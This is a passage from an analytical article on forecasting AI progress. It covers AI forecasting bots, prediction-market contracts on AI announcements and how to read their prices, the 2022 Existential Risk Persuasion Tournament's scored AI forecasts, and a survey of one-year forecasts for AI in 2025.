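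Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. The ordinary community falls between the professionals and the bots, but the best AI systems came close to the community prediction on the site's running leaderboard in May 2026. In the site's spring 2026 cup, a bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 most active entrants, so everyone who beat it was in that group and had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

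How well a bot forecasts depends on its software as well as its language model. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use the same short prompt with different models. The best of these came 2nd out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best one, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate software for research and for combining several forecasts.

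AI forecasters may owe some of their apparent skill to the human crowd. A commenter in *Forecasting and estimation* observed that the top systems on ForecastBench, a separate test of AI forecasters, have access to the crowd's forecast before they answer. A bot that starts from that forecast and adjusts it slightly will score well, but its agreement with the crowd isn't independent evidence that the crowd is right. The same commenter noted that ForecastBench and Metaculus's own trend both suggested AI would match the best human forecasters by June 2027. In June 2026, Metaculus users put the probability that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030 at 98%.

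Few of the questions in these tournaments concern AI. The questions cover petrol prices, global temperatures, Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing, and they resolve within months. Metaculus prompts its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for petrol prices, but it could mislead a bot about AI benchmarks, where the human crowd in the Open Philanthropy tournament expected too little change.

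## Prediction markets on AI events

In a prediction market, people stake something on their forecasts, which they don't do on Metaculus. The basic contract, a Yes contract, pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Each one has a matching No contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance should value the Yes contract at about 70 cents, so she expects to gain by buying it at 60 cents or selling it at 80. Prices move as people trade, and journalists commonly report a Yes price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

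A contract has several prices at once. On Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, some traders (makers) post offers and others (takers) accept them. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes Kalshi's market on US inflation for April 2025, six days before the official figure came out. A Yes contract on "above 0.3%" cost 32 cents and a No contract cost 72. Buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28, which was also the price of the last trade. The market's forecast was therefore between 28% and 32%, before a fee of up to 1.75 cents per contract.

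Even a single agreed price may differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which everyone has the same budget and spends all of it on the side they prefer. Suppose Yes costs 40 cents and No costs 60. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and a dollar buys more of the cheaper side, so the contracts match only if 40% of the traders buy Yes. Those buyers may put the probability of Yes anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the others anywhere from 0 to 40%. The average belief could then be as low as 16% or as high as 64%. For a price $p$, the limits are $p^2$ and $2p-p^2$. Few people stake everything they have, and under less extreme assumptions the price equals the average belief.

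Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, where people trade through pseudonymous accounts called wallets. Manifold uses play money called mana (written Ṁ), so a careless trader loses only points and some standing on the site. This weakens the incentive to be right, but also removes most of the reason to trade on a company's secrets.

### The AI contracts on offer in 2026

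Many AI contracts are bets on what a company will announce or which company will lead a ranking. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks a Polymarket contract of the first type. In early June 2026, with 211 days to go, Yes traded at 12 cents and $78,000 had been traded in total. The 2025 edition would pay Yes holders if OpenAI or an official representative announced that it had created AGI, and a consensus of credible reporting could also be used to settle the contract. It drew $358,000 of trading from about 1,000 traders, according to Struct, and the last Yes contracts sold for about a tenth of a cent.

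Kalshi has a similar contract with three deadlines, which only OpenAI's own statements can settle. An undated Solflare listing, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, shows Yes prices of 15 cents for before 2027, 26 cents for before 2028 and 44 cents for before 2030. The differences between these prices imply an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027 and an 18% chance of one during 2028 or 2029.

All of these prices concern what OpenAI will say, so 12 cents is an estimate of the chance that the company will announce AGI in 2026, which may differ from the chance that AGI will be built. OpenAI might claim AGI early for publicity or hold back for legal reasons, and if a rival built it first, the contract could still resolve "no". The Metaculus questions at least list tasks that a system must perform.

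The ranking contracts mostly use Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They therefore forecast popularity with voters, which is only loosely related to what a model can do. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, with $14,247 in total trading, had Google at 77 cents, OpenAI at 41 and xAI at 21. These prices add up to more than a dollar because several companies can reach the top during the year.

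A small change in wording makes a large difference to the price. On July 29, Yes on xAI having the best model at the end of December cost only 3 cents, as Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* records. One good week in spring would satisfy the first contract but not the second. (The two prices may also come from different months.)

Interest in such contracts varies widely. Accrue shows $2.0 million of trading on which company would have the second-best model at the end of December 2025. The contract broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have ranked above xAI if their scores were equal.

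On Manifold, the market *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test. Its criteria are still in draft, and its traders have been unsure what their bets covered. One bet everything on "after 2025", then wondered whether he would lose it all if the answer was 2051. Others replied that the last option, 2049, also covers later years.

The headline year on that market is also easy to misread because, according to one trader, Manifold shows the average year, not the median. Another trader had noticed that the headline was 2031 even though the years up to 2029 already held 62% of the probability. If traders put 60% on 2029 and 40% on the 2049 option, the median is 2029 and the average is 2037. The headline year was 2031 when total trading was Ṁ970,000, and it had been both 2036 and 2046 by the time trading reached Ṁ1.1 million. Money going into the final option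 could account for most of a change that large.

### Contracts that take years to pay

Money in a contract is tied up until the contract resolves or the holder finds a buyer. Suppose everyone agrees that an event three years away has a 5% chance of happening, cash earns 4% a year elsewhere, and the platform pays no interest.

A Yes contract will pay 5 cents on average in three years. At 4% interest, that is worth $5/1.04^3$, or about 4.4 cents, today, so nobody gains by paying more than that for Yes. A No contract will pay 95 cents on average, which is worth $95/1.04^3$, or about 84.5 cents, today. Nobody gains by paying more than that for No, so nobody gains by buying No while Yes costs less than 15.5 cents.

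Any Yes price between 4.4 and 15.5 cents is therefore consistent with the same belief. If an enthusiast pushes the price to 12 cents, a sceptic can buy No for 88 cents and expect 95 cents back. That returns 2.6% a year, less than the bank pays, so she doesn't trade and the price stays at 12 cents.

For a belief $q$, an interest rate $r$ and $T$ years to wait, the range runs from

$$\frac{q}{(1+r)^T}\quad\text{to}\quad 1-\frac{1-q}{(1+r)^T}$$

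The table shows how it widens at 4% interest.

| Years until payout | Yes prices that fit a 5% belief | Yes prices that fit a 50% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 48.1 to 51.9 cents |
| 3 | 4.4 to 15.5 cents | 44.4 to 55.6 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 to 35.8 cents | 33.8 to 66.2 cents |

For a given wait, the range of possible prices is equally wide for both beliefs, but the error can be proportionally much larger for an unlikely event. After three years' discounting, a 5% event can be priced at three times its probability, while the price of a 50% event is off by about a ninth at most. This is a serious drawback for AI forecasts, because people often want the odds of unlikely, distant events.

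Interest on open positions narrows the range. Kalshi has advertised 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions for accounts that meet a minimum balance. If that interest accrues on the purchase price, the three-year range for a 5% belief shrinks to about 4.9 to 6.5 cents.

Polymarket has offered a 4.00% reward, but only in certain markets. The blocmates article *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* lists political markets, including the 2028 US presidential election and leadership contests in Russia and China, but no AI markets. Both platforms can change their rates at any time.

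The interest traders lose by tying up their money has little effect on the price of contracts that end within months. With 211 days left and no reward for holding the contract, a price of 12 cents on OpenAI announcing AGI is consistent with traders agreeing on any probability from about 10.0% to 12.3%. Lost interest therefore can't explain why that price was so far above zero.

### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

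Three large-scale studies from 2026 compared market prices with outcomes. All three found some form of the favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and contracts on likely ones cost slightly too little.

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing time approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a loss of that size on a 5-cent contract means it wins only about 2% of the time. The error is small in percentage points, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a disaster has a 2% or a 5% chance.

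The bias appeared in every year of the data, though it was weaker in 2025. Makers and takers both lost money on cheap contracts, and takers lost more. Across all prices, takers lost 31% on the average contract and makers about 10%. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on the averaging method. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets up to March 2026. Weighted by money, purchases below 10 cents lost about 19%, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss was 6.3% when they weighted every contract equally. When they grouped related contracts into events and weighted every event equally, buyers gained 4.1%.

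The results differ because some events have many contracts. A question about which company will lead a ranking may have a contract for each of 14 companies, so averaging by contract gives it 14 times the weight of a yes-or-no question. Cheap contracts tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts, which is a reason to distrust low prices in markets on AI rankings.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also report results for a "Tech" category of 3,656 resolved contracts, which is the closest any of the three studies comes to a result on AI. Tech contracts bought below 10 cents lost 21% when each contract counted equally, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 36%. With the money pooled instead, the loss was 19%, which could be due to chance. Tech made up only about 1% of the money in their sample, and nobody knows how much of that concerned AI.

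Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from both exchanges, up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the price and $P$ is how often the event happened. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is 1, prices are calibrated. If $b$ is above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, and a reader should extremise them by raising the odds to the power $b$.

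On Kalshi, $b$ averaged 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. It also varied by subject. Among contracts priced at 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. Politics had the worst calibration of Le's six subjects but the best Brier score, 0.119, because its prices best separated events that happened from events that didn't.

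None of these studies isolates AI contracts, and it seems nobody else has either. Le's categories don't include technology, and the choice of category matters. The 12-cent price on OpenAI announcing AGI becomes about 7% with the average correction for contracts over a month from closing, 3% with the correction for sports, and 13% with the one for entertainment. AI announcements could resemble any of these, so we can't determine from other markets what probability the 12-cent price implied.

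### Thin trading and unclear outcomes

Many AI contracts trade too little for their prices to mean much. In Polymarket's list of companies that might reach first place in 2026, nine were priced between 7 and 11 cents, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Together, the nine contracts had attracted $3,808. Alibaba was priced at 9 cents although nobody had traded its contract, so that price presumably came from posted offers.

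The nine prices add up to 82 cents. Read as probabilities, they imply that the expected number of these outsiders to top the leaderboard at some point before the year ended was about 0.8, which looks far too high. But a trader who saw the mistake and bought No on all nine could make only a small profit, because so few people were available to take the other side.

Thin markets are also cheap to influence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move prices to support a story about when AGI will arrive, and that long-dated markets with little trading are especially vulnerable to this. Even in Kalshi's market on inflation, which is a popular economic statistic, the offers at the best Yes price came to just $33.60, with another $3,336 one cent higher. A contract that has traded $82 in total would probably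 cost very little to move. In an active market, other traders would profit by pushing the price back, but when the payout is years away and the platform pays no interest, correcting the price may earn less than a savings account.

More trading does not always reduce the bias. Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi's contracts into five groups by trading volume. The bias was strongest in the least-traded group, but it was no weaker in the most-traded group than in the middle one.

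A price also reflects traders' guesses about how someone will interpret the rules. Polymarket settles its AGI contract through UMA, where an approved person proposes an outcome that stands unless someone challenges it. If the challenge goes far enough, holders of UMA's digital token vote. ClearMarket notes that the contract allows several sources but has no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

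Live Science headlined its report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the claim that the world had entered "the AGI era". If OpenAI made such a statement, some traders could count it as an announcement that the company had created AGI, while others could object that the contract requires a system and the statement only describes a period. No dispute over the settlement of an AI contract seems to be on record, but a trader who expects one could reasonably pay more for a "yes" share than the probability of an unambiguous announcement, because an ambiguous one might also settle as "yes". On some yes-or-no contracts, Polymarket can also split the dollar between the two sides, so a price of 50 cents on those contracts may reflect an expected split.

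### Trading with inside knowledge

AI companies set their own release dates, and their staff know them before anyone else. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

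Polymarket's trades are public, though its users' names are not, so outsiders can look for suspicious bets. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, all on events connected with OpenAI, such as the launches of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In one case, 13 newly created wallets bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Another new wallet made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023. Good timing from a new wallet is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the owner worked at OpenAI or knew someone who did.

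US authorities have also charged a Google employee who won over $1 million on Polymarket (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). That case concerns company search data rather than an AI contract, but it shows that a trader with inside knowledge risks being charged as well as dismissed.

Insider trading can make a price more accurate. Suppose a contract on a launch this month costs 30 cents, and an engineer who knows the launch is tomorrow buys until the price reaches 80 cents. That evening, the price is a better forecast than it was before. But the people who sold to her have lost money to someone who already knew about the launch, and if this happens often, they may stop posting offers. The market then becomes thinner, and later prices are less informative when no insider is trading.

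The gain in accuracy is also modest for someone forecasting AI progress. The browser bets came hours before the announcement, too late to help anyone plan, and they revealed a company's schedule but nothing about how capable its next model would be. An employee who knew that a training run had gone unusually well would have more valuable information to trade on, but few contracts cover that directly.

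According to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, Kalshi bars anyone who holds material non-public information from trading its contract on top-ranked models, along with employees of the organisation that supplies the ranking. Those employees could influence the result as well as anticipate it, since they help to produce the ranking. The ban on trading with non-public information is harder to enforce, because hundreds of people at a large AI company may know a release date, and any of them can tell a friend.

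## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Prediction markets work badly for events decades away because few traders will tie up their money for that long. Ordinary forecasting tournaments have a similar weakness because organisers can't reward accuracy until a question resolves, and no forecaster could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes are hard to find.

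From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament designed with these problems in mind. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered questions about threats that could kill much or all of humanity, and about nearer events that might give early warning of them.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which the institute co-wrote. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about politics and the economy. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

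The institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59. The counts probably differ because a question that asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100 can count as one or as three. Some questions had answers due within three years, such as how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. After a second round of debate, everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

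The institute paid for accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. Suppose Maya puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% but expects the typical superforecaster to say 1%. She can report both numbers and earn a bonus if she is right about the superforecasters. This gives her a reason to study their arguments, and the organisers can score her prediction within months. But a participant who correctly predicts the others' forecasts earns the bonus even if those forecasts are wrong.

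Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction until the two groups converged. They didn't converge in most risk categories. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the Forecasting Research Institute reports 3% for experts in the field and 0.38% for superforecasters.

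The tournament's format may partly explain why participants rarely persuaded each other. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who might have persuaded others had left.

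The tournament's participants weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may come from who signed up.

### Four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had expected less AI progress than occurred. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

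| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scores can take so many values that the chance of any exact score, such as 80%, is close to zero. The usual solution is to ask how much probability a forecaster gave to that score or anything higher.

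The institute's benchmark figures are best read as the probability that forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 5% chance that the best score on a benchmark will be below 40%, a 50% chance that it will be below 55%, and a 95% chance that it will be below 85%. If the best model then scores 80%, that is five sixths of the way from 55% to 85%, so a straight line between the last two answers puts it at about the forecaster's 88th percentile. The forecaster therefore gave a probability of about 12% to a score of 80% or higher.

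On this reading, the ideal figure is 50% rather than 100%, because a calibrated forecaster's values average 50%, as in the directional test from the Open Philanthropy tournament. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is therefore close to ideal, since the result fell near the middle of what they expected. The superforecasters' 20.1% means the result mildly surprised them, as happens to a calibrated forecaster one time in five.

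The superforecasters' four results are harder to attribute to bad luck when taken together. If the four were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have an average as low as their 9.7% only about 0.1% of the time. But the same advances in language models probably improved all four results, and if they were perfectly correlated, the figure would be about 10%. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the same two calculations give 4% and 25%. So there is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

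A separate experiment found the same ordering. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises his results. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

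The experts' advantage in the XPT didn't extend to every AI question. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of growth in AI spending with estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch estimated growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Spending doubles in just under four years at 20% annual growth and in less than two and a half at 34%.

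Some of the XPT's written arguments suggest how this happened. When teams cited impressive recent progress as a reason to expect more, others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight. Giving the recent past less weight is sensible for most political and economic questions, but AI was improving unusually fast.

### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems for some of the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2023, no AI system could earn a single point, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems working together scored one point short of a gold medal.

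*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. Former medallists, not the IMO, graded OpenAI's proofs, but Google DeepMind's result was officially certified, so AI reached gold that year even if OpenAI's grading is discounted. In 2026, an openly documented system based on the Nemotron models won an officially graded gold with 30 points, one above the cutoff, as its developers report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

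XPT participants had forecast the year in which this would first happen. Their scores are:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, 8.6% | $(0.086-1)^2\approx0.84$ | $\ln 0.086\approx-2.45$ |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | $(0.023-1)^2\approx0.95$ | $\ln 0.023\approx-3.77$ |
| Always 50% | $0.25$ | $-0.69$ |

Both groups scored far worse than someone with no opinion would have. Their Brier scores were almost equally bad, but their log scores differed clearly because the experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did.

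The outcome doesn't prove that the 2.3% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But under either scoring rule, the experts' forecast had the better expected score if the real chance in 2022 was above about 5%. The real chance is unlikely to have been much lower than that, because two companies reached gold in the same month, a year after a near miss.

### Why the groups tied over all 38 questions

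Despite these results, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile of participants, and the difference could be due to chance.

The questions on climate technology show where the superforecasters made up ground.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
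|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, but the superforecasters were closer each time because they had expected less change than the experts did. They had also expected less change in AI, where it made their forecasts less accurate than the experts'.

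A small advantage on many questions can also outweigh a large loss on a few. Suppose the superforecasters did worse than the experts by 0.6 standard deviations on each of the four AI questions and better by only 0.07 on each of the other 34. The two groups' averages across all 38 questions would be almost equal. Someone choosing whom to ask about AI should therefore give the four AI results more weight than the overall tie, even though there are only four.

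Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue.

The mix of questions favoured these rules, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If a rare disaster doesn't happen by 2024, the no-change rule gets a perfect Brier score of zero. A careful forecaster who says 3% scores 0.0009, and one who says 20% after reading an alarming article scores 0.04. Individuals also add errors when they depart from a trend for reasons that turn out not to matter. The no-change rule would have failed on all four AI results, so its success over the whole set is a poor reason to use it for AI.

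Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a forecast from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend.

Taking the median of a group's forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Say five people forecast a benchmark score of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90. If the true score is 55, their average error is 12 points and the median has no error. If the true score is 80, the average error and the median's error are both 25 points, because four of the five forecasts were too low. The AI questions were more like the second case. Most people made the same mistake, so adding more forecasters with similar views would have improved the median little.

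### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the people who forecast 2024 well had also agreed about 2100, governments would have some reason to prefer their view of the long run.

How large a link could the study have found? A participant's score on a few dozen questions is partly luck, and luck weakens any correlation between that score and something else. With $k$ questions, the expected correlation is

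$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation with a person's real skill and $\rho$ measures how well the person's score on one question predicts the score on another. Single questions reveal little about skill, so let $\rho$ be 0.02, which is a guess.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.3. Then about 60% of the more skilled half of participants would fall on the same side of the risk debate, which would be worth knowing. With 38 questions, the formula gives an expected observed correlation of about 0.2. If all 169 participants had answered every question, the study would have had a 73% chance of detecting the correlation.

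But participants skipped many questions. Fewer than 50 answered the one about artificial general intelligence, for instance. If each person had answered only ten of the resolved questions, the expected correlation would fall to 0.12 and the chance of detecting it to 36%. The near-zero results are therefore evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

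More questions of the same kind would not settle the matter, because overall accuracy combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone can forecast energy costs very well and have no special insight into whether AI will kill everyone. Many of the short-run questions were also poor tests of the long-run dispute, because an event's outcome can't favour either side when both gave it the same probability. Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risks that near-term events were supposed to indicate.

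The two groups did give different forecasts for the Olympiad. Someone who thought in 2022 that they were equally likely to be right about the pace of AI should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after the gold medals. The result is only weak evidence about whose extinction forecasts are better, since a person can expect rapid progress and still believe that people will keep AI under control.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since looked for questions that divide the camps more sharply. In one project, it brought together 22 people from two camps, whose typical estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. It asked them to find the events before 2030 that would most change their minds. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for the same purpose and produced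 75 questions.

The long-run estimates may also depend on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its employees thought this probably affected tournament participants less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if a change of format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% only tenfold, the change would be about as large as the gap between their estimate and the AI experts'.

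### The AGI question that resolves in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Because it relies on his judgement, this question doesn't need the kind of Turing test whose absence has held up the Metaculus questions, but the answer depends on what he counts as AGI and whether he says it exists.

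AI experts gave this a 9% chance, which is the median of only five answers. Superforecasters gave it 1%, based on about 30 answers. The median across experts of every kind, between 12 and 15 people, was 3%.

The superforecasters' other answers about advanced AI were less consistent. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, though more superforecasters answered the survey and it offered no reward for accuracy.

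Superforecasters also gave only a 5% chance that a system passing a four-part test would appear before 2035. The test, which includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, is easier than the Metaculus definition of general AI, for which the crowd's latest date was November 2030.

If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the experts will have a log score of −2.41 and the superforecasters −4.61, a wider gap than at the Olympiad. If he doesn't, the scores will be −0.09 and −0.01. The superforecasters would then score better, but the difference would be so small that it would hardly help anyone choose between their 20.5% forecast for 2050 and the AI experts' 46%.

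## One-year survey forecasts and the AI 2027 scenario

One-year forecasts can be checked much sooner than the XPT's forecasts for 2030 or 2100. In late 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

The 421 forecasters were recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They chose to take part, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

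### Median forecasts and outcomes for 2025

Five questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer chores, and FrontierMath has very hard maths problems. Two other questions covered revenue and public opinion.

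| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

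OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so two rows have two starting values. On most benchmarks, the median forecast was far more accurate than a forecast of no change. SWE-bench Verified was an exception, where assuming no progress beyond the o3 result would have missed by 9.2 points, not much worse than the median's 7.1. On public concern, the median missed by almost 1.4 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2.

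The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects this was because some people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because regulators might take notice.

Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The share of ranges that contained the true value was between 70% and 87% on the benchmarks, 73% on public concern, and only 58% on revenue. These figures are a limited test of calibration because everyone forecast the same outcomes, so one surprising result can fall outside most people's ranges.

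### Three forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rates how far its models could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and 65% that the rating for model autonomy would rise from low to medium. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is

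$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2+(0.30-1)^2+(0.65-1)^2}{3}\approx0.26$$

That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast. Many participants argued that a model could not easily invent a new biological threat, but OpenAI's "high" level also covers a model that gives meaningful help to people with only basic training.

Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. Even if their probabilities had been exactly right and the questions independent, all three ratings would have risen about 12% of the time. The questions weren't independent, because OpenAI decides all three ratings. The forecasters also had to predict OpenAI's willingness to declare a higher risk, just as traders in the AGI contracts bet on what the company will announce.

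### Problems with the questions

A fourth risk question, on whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating from medium to high, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The median forecaster had given the increase a 40% chance.

The revenue question used an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). That total relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the three companies' true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the survey's baseline. Applying the same growth to Epoch AI's figure gives about $21.8 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. In proportional terms, the outdated baseline could account for roughly half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when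 many participants had assumed it would double or triple.

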